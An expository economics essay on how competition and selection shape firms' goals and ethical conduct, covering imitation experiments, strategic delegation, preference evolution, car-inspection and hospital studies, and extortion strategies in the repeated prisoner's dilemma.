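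The theorem assumes that firms can see one another's profits and look back only one period. A firm with a longer memory would notice that copying had reduced its profit from 900 to zero. The theorem also assumes that the firms have the same costs, and Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2008) show in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that the result depends heavily on this assumption.

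Suppose both firms make 45 tonnes, and one of them, which pays 50 less in rent, tries 44. With the saving on rent it earns 94, against the other firm's 45, so the other firm copies it, not knowing that the rent explains the difference. The low-rent firm can lead its rival down a tonne at a time to 22 tonnes each, about what a cartel would choose. It can also lead its rival back up. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that any difference in fixed costs, however small, has this effect if firms can adjust their output finely enough. The market then spends some time at every output level at which both firms make the same amount, and the theory no longer predicts a price equal to cost.

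They then tested this on 45 students at University College London, who played in groups of three for 60 rounds. The price was again 120 minus total output, but production cost nothing, so the Nash equilibrium was 30 units each and the Walrasian output 40. Players saw everyone's choices and earnings but didn't know how the choices determined the earnings. In eight of the fifteen groups, one player received a bonus of 50 points a round, which the players were not told about. In the earlier simulations, imitators in groups with such a bonus had earned over 35% more than in groups without one, not counting the bonus itself.

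The students' average output was nearly the same without the bonus (34.1 units) as with it (34.7). In both cases, profits were about 40% below the Nash level, and the most common choice was 40 units, the maximum. Random choices from the menu, which ran from 20 to 40, would have averaged about 30. Fifteen groups are too few to rule out a modest effect of the bonus, but there is no sign of the large effect that the simulations predicted.

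Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that the players may have been trying to beat one another. A fixed bonus doesn't change which output maximizes a player's lead, because it adds the same amount to that lead whatever the player does. An experiment in Barcelona indirectly supports this reading. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999), in *Imitation of Successful Behavior in Cournot Markets*, put 126 students into markets of two or three firms. In some sessions, they made calculation hard by setting a one-minute limit and arranging the information awkwardly. They also marked the most profitable output on the screen with a border of asterisks, but the players were still reluctant to copy it. In another session, only the player with the higher profit in each pair was paid, and every player chose the Walrasian output in the last two periods.

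So paying people by rank produced the competitive outcome more reliably than making imitation easy. The students in London had less to calculate with than those in Barcelona, which may be why the outcomes differed. Imitation is also hard to identify from single decisions. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend point out that a player who matches a rival's high output may be copying success or retaliating in the hope that both will cut back.

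### A manager who wants something else

The firm that went to 45 tonnes lost money because its rival stayed at 30. If the rival had known of the move in advance, it would have cut its own output to 22.5 tonnes, and the firm would have earned 1,012.5 instead of 900. An output of 45 tonnes is the most profitable choice against a rival that cuts back in response.

A profit maximizer would struggle to convince its rival that it will make 45 tonnes. Once the rival has cut back to 22.5 tonnes, the profit maximizer would earn more by making 33.75 tonnes, which brings in a profit of 1,139. A rival that foresees this has no reason to cut back so far. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a decision rule can be valuable because it commits the person who follows it. In the 1980s John Vickers, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, and Sklivas showed how a firm's owner can make such a commitment by hiring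 a manager and paying them for something other than profit, which economists call strategic delegation.

Suppose the manager's bonus depends on profit with weight $w$ and on revenue with weight $1-w$. Profit is revenue minus cost, so the manager maximizes

$$w(\text{revenue} - \text{cost}) + (1-w)\,\text{revenue} = \text{revenue} - w \times \text{cost}.$$

The manager therefore acts as if a tonne cost $30w$ to make. With a weight of 0.25 on profit and 0.75 on revenue, that cost is 7.5 instead of 30. If the other firm's manager earns a bonus on profit alone and knows about this contract, the first firm makes 45 tonnes in equilibrium and the other makes 22.5. The owner who wrote the contract earns 1,012.5, and the rival earns 506.25.

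The other owner can do the same. When each owner picks the best contract given the other's, both put a weight of 0.4 on profit. Each manager then acts as if a tonne cost 12, so each firm makes 36 tonnes, the price falls from 60 to 48, and each owner earns 648. Each would earn 900 if both went back to paying managers on profit alone, but an owner who did so while the other did not would earn only 576.

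Because these owners want only profit, they hire managers who want something else. An outsider who studied the managers would conclude that the firms care too much about sales. Competition has changed the managers' goals but not the owners'.

This works only if the rival can see the contract and the owner cannot secretly change it. If the owner could secretly tell the manager to maximize profit after the rival had cut back, the firm would earn about 127 more, and a rival that suspected this would not cut back as far. Bloomfield found some field evidence on this in chief executives' pay. Firms appear to adjust their own production when rivals disclose that they reward revenue, and there is no similar evidence for contracts that rivals keep private. The evidence is descriptive, so something else about firms that disclose such contracts might explain it. Owners may also be unable to set the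 contract's terms alone. Fanti, Gori and Sodini (2017), in *Managerial Delegation Theory Revisited*, show that the standard results may fail when managers bargain over their pay.

### When firms set prices

The best contract changes direction if the managers choose prices instead of quantities. Suppose the firms now sell different grades of cement, still at a cost of 30 a tonne, and the number of tonnes each sells is 60 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. At the Nash equilibrium, each charges 60, sells 30 tonnes and earns 900, as before.

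When firms compete on price, one firm's best response to another's price cut is to cut its own price, whereas in the quantity example the rival responded to expansion by producing less. An aggressive manager therefore hurts the owner, who does better with one less eager to sell. A bonus of 1.125 times profit minus 0.125 times revenue leads the manager to charge 62, and the rival responds by charging 60.50. The contract raises the owner's profit to 904, but the rival gains more and earns 930. If both owners choose their best contracts, prices settle at about 62.70 and each owner earns about 937.

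Delegation thus lowers the owners' profits when firms compete on quantity and raises them when firms compete on price. In Sklivas's terms, the first case moves conduct towards perfect competition and the second towards collusion. But Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, find that if owners can also tie a manager's pay to the rival's profit, the outcome is the same whether managers set prices or quantities.

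A spiteful firm still undercuts its rival when firms compete on price. If one firm cuts its price from 60 to 55 while the other stays at 60, it earns 875 and the other earns 825. Two firms that cared only about their lead over each other would each charge 52.50. Price competition rewards a commitment to gentle pricing that rivals can see and respond to, but selection by rank would still favour the firm that undercuts.

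### Goals that rivals can see

An owner who already wants something besides profit doesn't need to hire anyone. Suppose an owner overrates the profit on each tonne by 3, and the rival knows it. At the new equilibrium, the owner makes 32 tonnes and the rival makes 29. If the rival had stayed at 30, the owner's two extra tonnes would have cost the owner 4. But the rival makes one tonne less, which raises the price by 1 on all 32 of the owner's tonnes and brings in 32. The owner's profit is therefore 928 instead of 900.

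*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that this result extends well beyond cement. Near the most profitable choice, a small error barely reduces profit, for the same reason that uniform pricing costs retail chains so little. But the rival's response to a small distortion usually changes profit in proportion to the distortion. So in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goal, some amount of distortion in one direction or the other raises the player's actual payoff. The argument needs choices that vary smoothly, like tonnage, and doesn't carry over directly to games with only a few possible moves.

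If types with higher material payoffs then multiply at the expense of others, the population will not converge on payoff maximizers. Using a version of the two-firm example where the products differ slightly, Heifetz and colleagues calculate that the surviving owners overrate each tonne by close to 18 as the products become nearly identical. As when both owners delegate, each makes about 36 tonnes of cement and earns about 648, which is 20% more cement and 28% less profit than if both maximized profit.

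*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), a companion paper by the same three economists, gives a rule for which distortion survives, based on how rivals respond. When a rival's extra effort hurts a player and leads the player to do less, as when firms compete on quantity, some spite towards the rival survives. When one firm's higher prices help the other and lead it to raise its own, some concern for the rival's profit survives. That concern can be genuine, but it survives because it raises the firm's own profit.

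When nobody can observe anyone's preferences, however, maximizing one's own payoff is evolutionarily stable, as Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, among others, have shown. If the rival can't tell that the owner overrates cement, the rival stays at 30 tonnes, and the owner makes 31.5 tonnes and earns 897.75 instead of 900. But partial visibility may be enough for a bias to survive. In the example of Heifetz and colleagues, owners remain biased even when rivals observe the bias with some error or in only some of their dealings.

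When goals are visible, the result also depends on which goals owners can have. Heifetz and colleagues let owners differ only in the strength of one bias. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allowed any preferences, and found that with visible goals only outcomes that give the players the highest possible payoff can be stable. For example, if owners were each stuck earning 648, newcomers who recognized one another could make 22.5 tonnes each when they met, earning 1,012.5 each, and 36 tonnes against everyone else. They would soon outgrow the rest, and buyers would pay 75 a tonne instead of 48.

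Such an arrangement is vulnerable to impostors. An owner who passes for one of the newcomers and makes 33.75 tonnes earns 1,139, about 127 more than an honest one. According to *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019), an efficient outcome of this kind is stable, under mild assumptions, only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. In this example, cooperation breaks down if faking the right goals costs less than 127.

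The finding that hidden distortions die out depends on a large population. The secretly biased owner at 31.5 tonnes loses 2.25, but the rival loses 45. Among a thousand firms paired at random, the rival's loss barely changes the average, and the biased owner slowly falls behind. With twenty firms or fewer, the biased owner earns more than the average of the others, so selection favours the bias even though nobody can see it.

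## What competition does to moral limits on conduct

The owners in the last examples differed in how much they valued cement. Owners can also differ in what they refuse to do to sell it, such as dumping slag in a river. Whether competition weakens these refusals depends largely on whether firms can change their prices and whether customers like or dislike the misconduct.

### Scruples that cost money

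In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) argues that people often blame greed for conduct that competition spreads. Suppose the owner of a shoe factory dislikes employing children and will pay something to avoid it. Shleifer treats this willingness to pay as a normal good, which people buy less of when their income falls. Children cost less to employ than adults, even allowing for their lower output, so a factory that hires them can cut its price. The market price then falls, the other owners earn less, and those who had refused to hire children become less willing to pay to avoid it. This is a pressure effect, but if profits are so thin that refusing means bankruptcy, selection also removes the owners who still refuse.

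Competition among firms spreads the kind of bribe that cheats the treasury. An importer who bribes a customs officer to overlook a tariff has lower costs than one who pays it, so honest importers must do the same or lose business. Neither the importer nor the officer has any reason to tell the police. But when an official demands a bribe on top of the normal fee for a permit, the firm's costs rise and it has a reason to complain. In some countries, though, senior officials auction government posts, and the people who can pay most for a post are those who will collect the most bribes of either kind.

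Shleifer also applies the argument to executive pay, inflated earnings reports and universities' commercial ventures. During the technology bubble of the late 1990s, for example, a company that exaggerated its earnings could raise money cheaply and buy other companies with its overvalued shares. Companies that reported their earnings without exaggeration risked being taken over in this way.

Shleifer doubts that appeals to conscience can do much where competition is keen. Nike can afford to stop using child labour because its name earns it extra profit, but a subcontractor without a famous name can't. He also doubts that shoppers will solve the problem, since most want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them. He is still hopeful, because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct and enforce their laws better. Their ideas of right and wrong may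 also become less tribal. He offers this as a belief, without data of his own, and future wealth doesn't help an owner who is about to go bankrupt.

### When the number of rivals makes no difference

In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) accept that a firm can lose customers because of its scruples, but they prove that under fairly general conditions, stronger competition doesn't make the firm any less scrupulous.

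Consider garages that inspect cars for air pollution. Let $a$ be how strict a garage is. Drivers dislike strictness as much as they would dislike paying an extra $\phi(a)$, so a garage that charges $p$ has a net price of $\hat p = p + \phi(a)$. The number of drivers who come is $D(\hat p)$, and each inspection costs the garage $c$. The owner also cares about clean air. Let $W(a)$ be the good that one inspection does, and $\alpha$ the weight the owner gives it relative to profit. The owner then maximizes

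$$(p - c + \alpha W(a))\,D(\hat p) = (\hat p - \phi(a) - c + \alpha W(a))\,D(\hat p).$$

Now suppose that whenever the garage becomes stricter, it lowers its fee just enough to keep the net price the same. It then keeps all its drivers, and strictness affects only $\alpha W(a) - \phi(a)$. The best choice satisfies

$$\alpha W'(a) = \phi'(a).$$

Demand no longer appears in the condition, so the only garage in the county and a garage with twenty rivals choose the same strictness. Dewatripont and Tirole call this the irrelevance result. If $W(a) = 2\sqrt{a}$ and $\phi(a) = a$, the condition becomes $\alpha/\sqrt{a} = 1$, so $a = \alpha^2$. An owner with $\alpha = 1$ chooses a strictness of 1, an owner with $\alpha = 0.5$ chooses 0.25, and one who cares only about money chooses zero.

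Losing drivers to rivals makes no difference because competition has two effects that cancel exactly. It makes drivers quicker to leave, but it also lowers prices, which makes each driver less worth keeping. Let $\eta$ be the proportional fall in demand when the net price rises by one unit, so more competition means a higher $\eta$. At the best price, each driver is worth $1/\eta$ to the owner, counting both the profit and the clean air. If the garage becomes slightly stricter without cutting its fee, it loses a fraction $\eta$ of its drivers per unit of strictness. The owner's loss per unit of strictness is therefore $\eta \times 1/\eta = 1$ for each driver the garage serves, whatever $\eta$ is.

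The same reasoning applies when scruples raise costs. Suppose builders will pay 3 more per tonne for cement made without polluting the river, and clean disposal of the slag costs 2 per tonne. The single-minded cement program has an $\alpha$ of zero, but it will dispose of the slag cleanly, with nine rivals or none, because it gains 1 per tonne. If clean disposal costs 4, it will dump the slag however many rivals it has. Ricard's merchant behaved well because customers could go elsewhere. A monopolist's customers can't, but it can still charge them more for something they prefer if they can tell the difference.

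The result holds only if the cost of scruples and the owner's concern about harm both grow in proportion to output. An owner who worries twice as much about 2 tonnes of pollution as about 1 tonne meets the second condition. So does an owner who counts the whole industry's pollution and expects another firm to take any polluting job that one firm refuses.

That excuse does influence people. Dewatripont and Tirole describe an experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech in which participants could take 10 euros or give up the money to save a mouse. Many more took the money when the mouse would survive only if all eight people in a group refused it. The irrelevance result still holds when people reason this way, because a garage that keeps its drivers by cutting its fee still does more good by inspecting their cars more strictly.

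The result fails for an owner who follows a rule without counting how many people it protects. Suppose a garage owner would give up 100 a year to be able to say truthfully that the garage never passes a failing car. If cheating brings in an extra 1 per car, the owner stays honest with 80 cars a year and cheats with 120. New garages that take some of the cars would then make this owner more honest, but competition that lets a few garages grow at the expense of the rest would make those few less honest.

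Dewatripont and Tirole's model also leaves out Shleifer's income effect, in which owners become less generous as their profits fall. The owner in the model gives up profit for clean air at the same rate whether rich or poor. If Shleifer is right, competition can erode scruples even when all prices can adjust freely. His assumption seems more plausible for a struggling family business than for a company with thousands of shareholders.

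Pay may matter more than the number of rivals. A manager who receives only part of the profit weighs the harm against that part. In the garage example, a manager with a personal $\alpha$ of 0.1 who gets 10% of the profit behaves like an owner with an $\alpha$ of 1. Doubling the share to 20% has the same effect as halving $\alpha$, and strictness falls from 1 to 0.25. Dewatripont and Tirole connect this with a study of US nursing homes by Gupta, Howell and colleagues, who found that private equity ownership raised the short-term mortality of Medicare patients by 10%. Private equity firms usually tie managers' pay closely to profit, but a takeover changes much more than pay.

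### When prices can't fall

A strict garage keeps its drivers by charging less. If the state sets the fee, the garage can't do this, and its best choice satisfies

$$\alpha W'(a) = \eta\,(p - c + \alpha W(a))\,\phi'(a).$$

Suppose the state sets the fee at 1 above cost, and the owner has an $\alpha$ of 0.5. When $\eta$ is 2/3, the owner would have chosen that fee anyway, and strictness is 0.25. Then new garages open and $\eta$ rises to 1.6. An owner free to set the fee would cut it to 0.125 above cost and remain just as strict. With the fee fixed at 1 above cost, strictness falls to about 0.06, because drivers leave more readily and the owner still loses a profit of 1 on each driver who leaves. If drivers preferred strict inspections, the same pressure would make garages stricter.

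Prices also can't fall indefinitely when a firm has to cover its costs. The owner's preferred fee satisfies

$$p - c = \frac{1}{\eta} - \alpha W(a),$$

which in the example is $1/\eta - 2\alpha^2$. An owner with $\alpha = 1$ makes a loss once $\eta$ exceeds 0.5, and one with $\alpha = 0.5$ makes a loss once $\eta$ exceeds 2. These owners choose to lose money because they value each strict inspection for its own sake and will subsidize it to attract more drivers.

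An owner with no outside money has to stop cutting the fee when it reaches cost. After that, the only way to keep drivers is to be less strict. If $\eta$ is the same at every price, the best strictness becomes $1/(2\eta)$, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$.

| Sensitivity of demand, $\eta$ | Strictness if $\alpha = 1$ | Strictness if $\alpha = 0.5$ | Strictness if $\alpha = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
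| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 12.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The most scrupulous owner reaches the limit first and gives way, while the others carry on as before. Eventually all three behave like the least scrupulous one, though none has changed their values.

Dewatripont and Tirole prove a more general version for markets where customers prefer lax suppliers. As competition intensifies, the conduct of every supplier, including non-profits, approaches what the least scrupulous for-profit firm would choose freely. The entry of one for-profit firm can be enough to lower standards throughout a market that previously contained only non-profits.

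In this version, suppliers care about the total harm in the market, so a strict garage's only reason to subsidize inspections is to take drivers from laxer ones. If every garage were equally strict, none would have a reason to sell at a loss, and the break-even limit would never constrain them. The scrupulous firm is therefore hurt by its rivals being less scrupulous.

### Car inspections in New York

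New York State licenses private garages to inspect cars and sets the fee, at about \$27 around New York City and \$11 elsewhere. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Garages have good reason to please drivers, because those whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year. The repair work is worth far more than the fee. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for instance, cost an estimated \$2,200 a year.

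The study compared cars of the same make and model, adjusting for age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each additional facility within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed on average, so each additional facility turned slightly more than one in every hundred failures into passes.

Bennett and colleagues could not observe mechanics cheating, but they found several patterns that would be hard to explain by cars being better maintained in areas with many testing facilities. Pass rates didn't rise with the number of nearby facilities at the 442 that have no customers to lose because they test only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and universities. Nor did they rise for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around.

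Older cars provide the most specific evidence. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators, which stay unset until someone has driven the car for a while. Cars from model year 2000 or earlier can pass with two unset indicators, while newer cars are allowed only one, which makes the trick harder. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

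Recently opened garages responded most strongly to competition. Each extra rival raised their pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for established garages. Where there were no rivals nearby, new garages were stricter than established ones. About 40% of new garages closed within a year, so they had very little slack.

This fits the prediction for fixed prices, with some reservations. Bennett and colleagues compared places with many garages to places with few, rather than following the same garages as rivals arrived. Garages set their own repair prices, so a strict one could try to win drivers back with cheap repairs. The data cover inspections but not repair bills, so they can't show whether any garage did this. The model also implies that a higher fixed fee should make garages laxer, because each driver brings in more money. Near the border between the two fee zones, the study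 found no clear difference in how garages responded to competition, though the \$16 difference in fees is small compared with the value of years of repair work.

### Non-profit hospitals among profit-making ones

A non-profit hospital can set some of its prices, but in the long run has to cover its costs. *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2007) examined how the services of general hospitals in US metropolitan areas varied with the ownership of neighbouring hospitals. Slightly under two-thirds of these hospitals were non-profits. Where profit-making hospitals had a large share of the market, non-profits were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones, such as treatment for HIV/AIDS. Government hospitals showed a similar but weaker pattern, and profit-making hospitals showed no systematic difference.

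Horwitz and Nichols think the evidence best fits non-profit hospitals that try to provide as much care themselves as they can afford. When for-profit neighbours attract the patients who bring in money, a mix of services that used to break even begins to lose money, and the non-profit has to change it. Consistent with this, the neighbours had no significant effect on the non-profits' operating margins. Non-profits that mainly wanted to see a community's needs met should offer more of the unprofitable services their neighbours neglect, but these hospitals offer fewer. Their neighbours' ownership also affects which services they offer, which it should not do if they were secretly seeking profit.

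Horwitz and Nichols consider their findings on home health care and skilled nursing perhaps their most convincing evidence, according to a passage quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist. The profitability of these services went from doubtful to clear and back. In the most profitable years, non-profits were more likely to offer them if they had many for-profit neighbours. When profits fell, that difference disappeared or, by some estimates, the non-profits with many for-profit neighbours dropped the services faster than the others did.

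Horwitz and Nichols found the same pattern in rural areas (*Rural Hospital Ownership*, 2011). In both settings, however, for-profit hospitals may choose places where profitable services are in demand, and non-profits there would then offer more of those services even without for-profits nearby. The 2007 study got similar results when it classified each hospital by its initial market, but this removes only part of the problem.

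Unlike drivers, who want garages to do lax inspections, patients with HIV want hospitals to treat them. The pressure on hospitals comes from who pays for treatment and how much. A hospital that closes an unprofitable clinic has stopped doing something good, but it hasn't cheated anyone. The study therefore supports the claim that having to break even limits what a well-meaning organization can do, but offers less support for the claim that customers corrupt their suppliers.

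### Fewer penalties after tariff cuts

In *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary companies, which can mostly set their own prices. In contrast to the New York result, firms under more threat from competitors had fewer violations and lower penalties. The study matched US records of violations and penalties with company data for 2000 to 2018, giving 64,173 yearly observations of 8,427 firms. It measured the threat to each firm by how far rivals changed the product descriptions in their annual reports towards that firm's own products.

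Chen and colleagues then looked at 36 large cuts in import tariffs, which expose domestic manufacturers to more foreign competition. Each cut was at least three times the median for its industry. Penalties at affected firms fell by about 18.6% from the three years before a cut to the three years after, relative to firms that had no such cut. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and invented tariff cuts assigned at random showed no effect.

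The result barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because firms had no recorded violation in about 88% of the yearly observations. Workplace safety cases make up about 40% of all violations, and import competition may reduce these simply by closing some of the factories where accidents would have happened. The comparison adjusts for a firm's total assets, which only partly accounts for such closures. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, members of the same team had called competition an effective deterrent, but in the 2026 article they are cautious about claiming that it caused the decline.

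The proposed explanation is that misconduct hurts a firm more when the people it depends on have alternatives. Sales growth slowed after a violation, and slowed more at firms with close rivals. Violations against employees were followed by lower productivity and higher staff turnover, mainly in competitive markets, where investors also demanded higher returns from offenders. Firms under competitive threat had fewer injuries and, by an indirect measure, spent more on safety.

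Flammer (2015), in *Does product market competition foster corporate social responsibility?*, found an even more favourable response to earlier tariff cuts, from 1992 to 2005. US manufacturers became more active in social responsibility, apparently to stand out from foreign rivals. Chen and colleagues found no such effort in their own data, where firms seem only to have avoided scandal.

### Whether competing changes people's values

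All these firms could have changed their conduct without anyone in them changing their mind about right and wrong. Experiments can test more directly whether competing makes people care less about acting morally. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked research teams around the world to each design an online experiment on this question, with one group that competed and one that did not. They picked 50 of the 95 submitted designs at random, and 45 were ready in time. They then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to these 45 experiments, about 400 to each.

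Across all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time. Four designs showed a clear negative effect and one showed a clear positive effect. The designs' results varied much more than chance would produce. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single design picked at random could plausibly show anything from a harmful effect of 0.48 standard deviations to a beneficial one of 0.31.

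The average may slightly overstate the harm, because in four of the designs people may have dropped out of one group more than the other. Allowing for this reduces the effect to 0.066. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect on average.

The designs measured different things. In one, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, for 10 pence per correct answer. Competitors got another 70 pence if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent. Lying paid better in the competitive group, so more lying there wouldn't show that anyone's values had changed. In another design, people first did a dull task. In the competitive group, the best performer out of 25 won £10. Everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. Giving could not affect who won, so a drop in donations would suggest that competing had made people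 less generous, at least briefly.

If competition worked only by making misconduct more profitable, its effect should appear only in designs where immoral behaviour could help a person win. Huber and colleagues found no significant difference between the 26 designs of this kind and the 19 others, but with so few designs they could easily have missed one. The experiments are therefore consistent with competition slightly changing people's values, but they don't establish that it does, and strangers competing online for a few pounds may tell us little about managers who compete for years.

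In an experiment closer to a real market, however, more competition did not reduce concern for the people pollution would harm. Bartling, Weber and Yao, cited by Dewatripont and Tirole, let sellers choose both a price and whether to make a clean or a polluting product. The finding matches what the irrelevance result predicts when prices are free.

### What customers want and what they can see

Differences in what customers want explain much of the conflict between the findings on garages and manufacturers. A driver with a faulty car wants the inspector to break the rules and can see at once whether it has happened. A customer who reads that a manufacturer has endangered its workers or sold an unsafe product has a reason to leave. Competition makes both kinds of firm more afraid of losing customers, so it pushes the garages towards misconduct and the manufacturers away from it. Consistent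 with this, the garages became laxer only for drivers who might go elsewhere, and the manufacturers lost more sales after a violation when buyers had alternatives.

But the two settings also differ in whether firms can set their prices. With flexible prices, the irrelevance result predicts no change, even if customers dislike misconduct, yet Chen and colleagues found a decline. This may be because a scandal damages trust in everything a company sells, whereas Dewatripont and Tirole mostly consider conduct that customers can observe before they buy. Comparing car inspections in a state that sets the fee with those in a state that doesn't would help separate the effect of fixed prices from the effect of what customers want.

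Environmental violations were also less common among firms under competitive threat. This is harder to explain by customers' wishes, because the victims are often neither customers nor employees. Sales grew more slowly after such violations, which suggests that some buyers care, but share prices showed no clear reaction.

Customers can't punish a firm for dumping slag at night if they don't see it, or an AI developer for breaking safety commitments they can't check. When customers can see what harms others and like it, as drivers do and as audiences may when developers train language models to win them over, competition makes conduct worse even without price cuts. Official penalties cover only misconduct that someone discovered. If competition led firms to clean up what the public can see and cut corners where nobody looks, recorded violations could fall even if total harm had grown.

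## Repeated dealings and dependence on a shared resource

An agent that takes too much can lose customers, face retaliation the next time it meets those it exploited, or use up the resource it lives on. Game theorists have worked out when the threat of retaliation keeps selfish players cooperating. Biologists have studied resource depletion in parasites, which may kill their host before the infection has spread.

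### When retaliation sustains cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two players who care only about their own points both defect.

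Now suppose that after every round there is a probability $\delta$ of another. One player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. The other player can gain 2 points by defecting, since that round brings 5 instead of 3. But each later round then brings 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. The expected number of later rounds is $\delta + \delta^2 + \dots = \delta/(1-\delta)$, so defecting does not pay if

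$$2 \le 2\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Cooperation can therefore last if the players expect at least one more round on average. If they retaliate more mildly, they must expect a longer future. A player who uses tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. A partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 and then 0, while one who cooperates steadily earns 3 and then, with probability $\delta$, another 3. Steady cooperation does at least as well only if $3 + 3\delta \ge 5$, so $\delta$ has to be at least two-thirds.

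The players' goals are the same as in the single round. If both know which round is the last, they have nothing to lose by defecting in it. That means they also have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start.

Repetition doesn't guarantee a fair division. With a long enough future, the game has many equilibria besides equal cooperation, and in most of them one player earns more than the other, as *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* points out.

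### Strategies that extort

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose an unequal division alone, using a rule that depends only on the previous round. Suppose Anna wants her average gain over the 1 point from mutual defection to be three times Ben's. One of their rules for doing this is:

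| Last round | Anna earned | Ben earned | Anna's gain minus three times Ben's | Anna's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only Anna cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only Ben cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To get the last column, count Anna's last move as 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected, then add the fourth column divided by 26. After mutual cooperation, for example, her chance of cooperating again is 1 − 4/26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the frequency of Anna's cooperation can't keep rising or falling for ever. The fourth column must therefore also average zero. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the average scores, then whatever Ben does,

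$$s_A - 1 = 3\,(s_B - 1).$$

Ben earns most by always cooperating. Anna then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73, while Ben averages 1.91. She does better than under mutual cooperation, and he does worse. Remembering more of the game would not help him. Anna could demand a larger multiple, which would raise her best score towards 4.33, but Ben's would fall towards 1, leaving him hardly any reason to cooperate.

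If Ben realizes that Anna might change her rule, he can refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum, and note that refusing is useless if Anna has fixed her rule and will not reconsider it.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous partner. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous partners did, because people withheld some cooperation from the extortioners at a cost to themselves.

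The result reversed in another experiment, which used long games and told participants they were playing a computer. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity, and that over half of the extortionate programs scored above the mutual cooperation payoff. People may see little point in punishing a program to change its behavior. The title of *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* indicates that punishment also fails to discipline extortioners who receive a bonus for outscoring their partner.

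### Extortioners among their own kind

As a strategy spreads, it meets copies of itself more often. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, point out that extortioners score very poorly against one another. Once both defect in the same round, neither cooperates again, so each averages 1 point per round.

Compare them with players who use win-stay, lose-shift. These players repeat their last move if it earned 3 or 5, and switch if it earned 0 or 1. Against Anna's rule, the long-run averages are:

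| Average score of | Against an extortioner | Against a win-stay, lose-shift player |
|---|---|---|
| An extortioner | 1 | 2.36 |
| A win-stay, lose-shift player | 1.45 | 3 |

The extortioner wins every match between the two types, 2.36 to 1.45. But against either type of opponent, a win-stay player earns more than an extortioner would, so extortion dies out in a large population.

The number of players matters here for the same reason as with spite between firms. With only two players, the extortioner earns 2.36 and the win-stay player 1.45, so the extortioner is the one that others copy. With three players who all play one another, extortioners still average more. With five or more, win-stay players average more in every possible mixture. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) shows that, in a closely related game, win-stay players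 always earn more once the population exceeds one plus the extortion factor, a threshold of 4 here.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also simulated populations in which a newcomer could use any rule based on the previous round. With their payoffs, extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten. In larger ones, it could still help cooperation get started. A lone win-stay player among unconditional defectors averages 0.5 while they average 1, so it can't spread. But extortioners earn the same as defectors, so they can replace them by chance. Among extortioners, the win-stay player averages 1.45 while they average 1, and cooperation takes over.

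Extortion can last in a large population if the victims belong to a different population. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund modelled hosts and the microbes living inside them. Extortionate hosts never play against each other, so they avoid the low scores in the first column. If the microbes evolve much faster than the hosts, they adapt by cooperating, and in one simulation the hosts took more than 90% of the gains on average. The slower population benefits because it is committed, much as an owner can benefit from a manager's contract that rivals know will not change.

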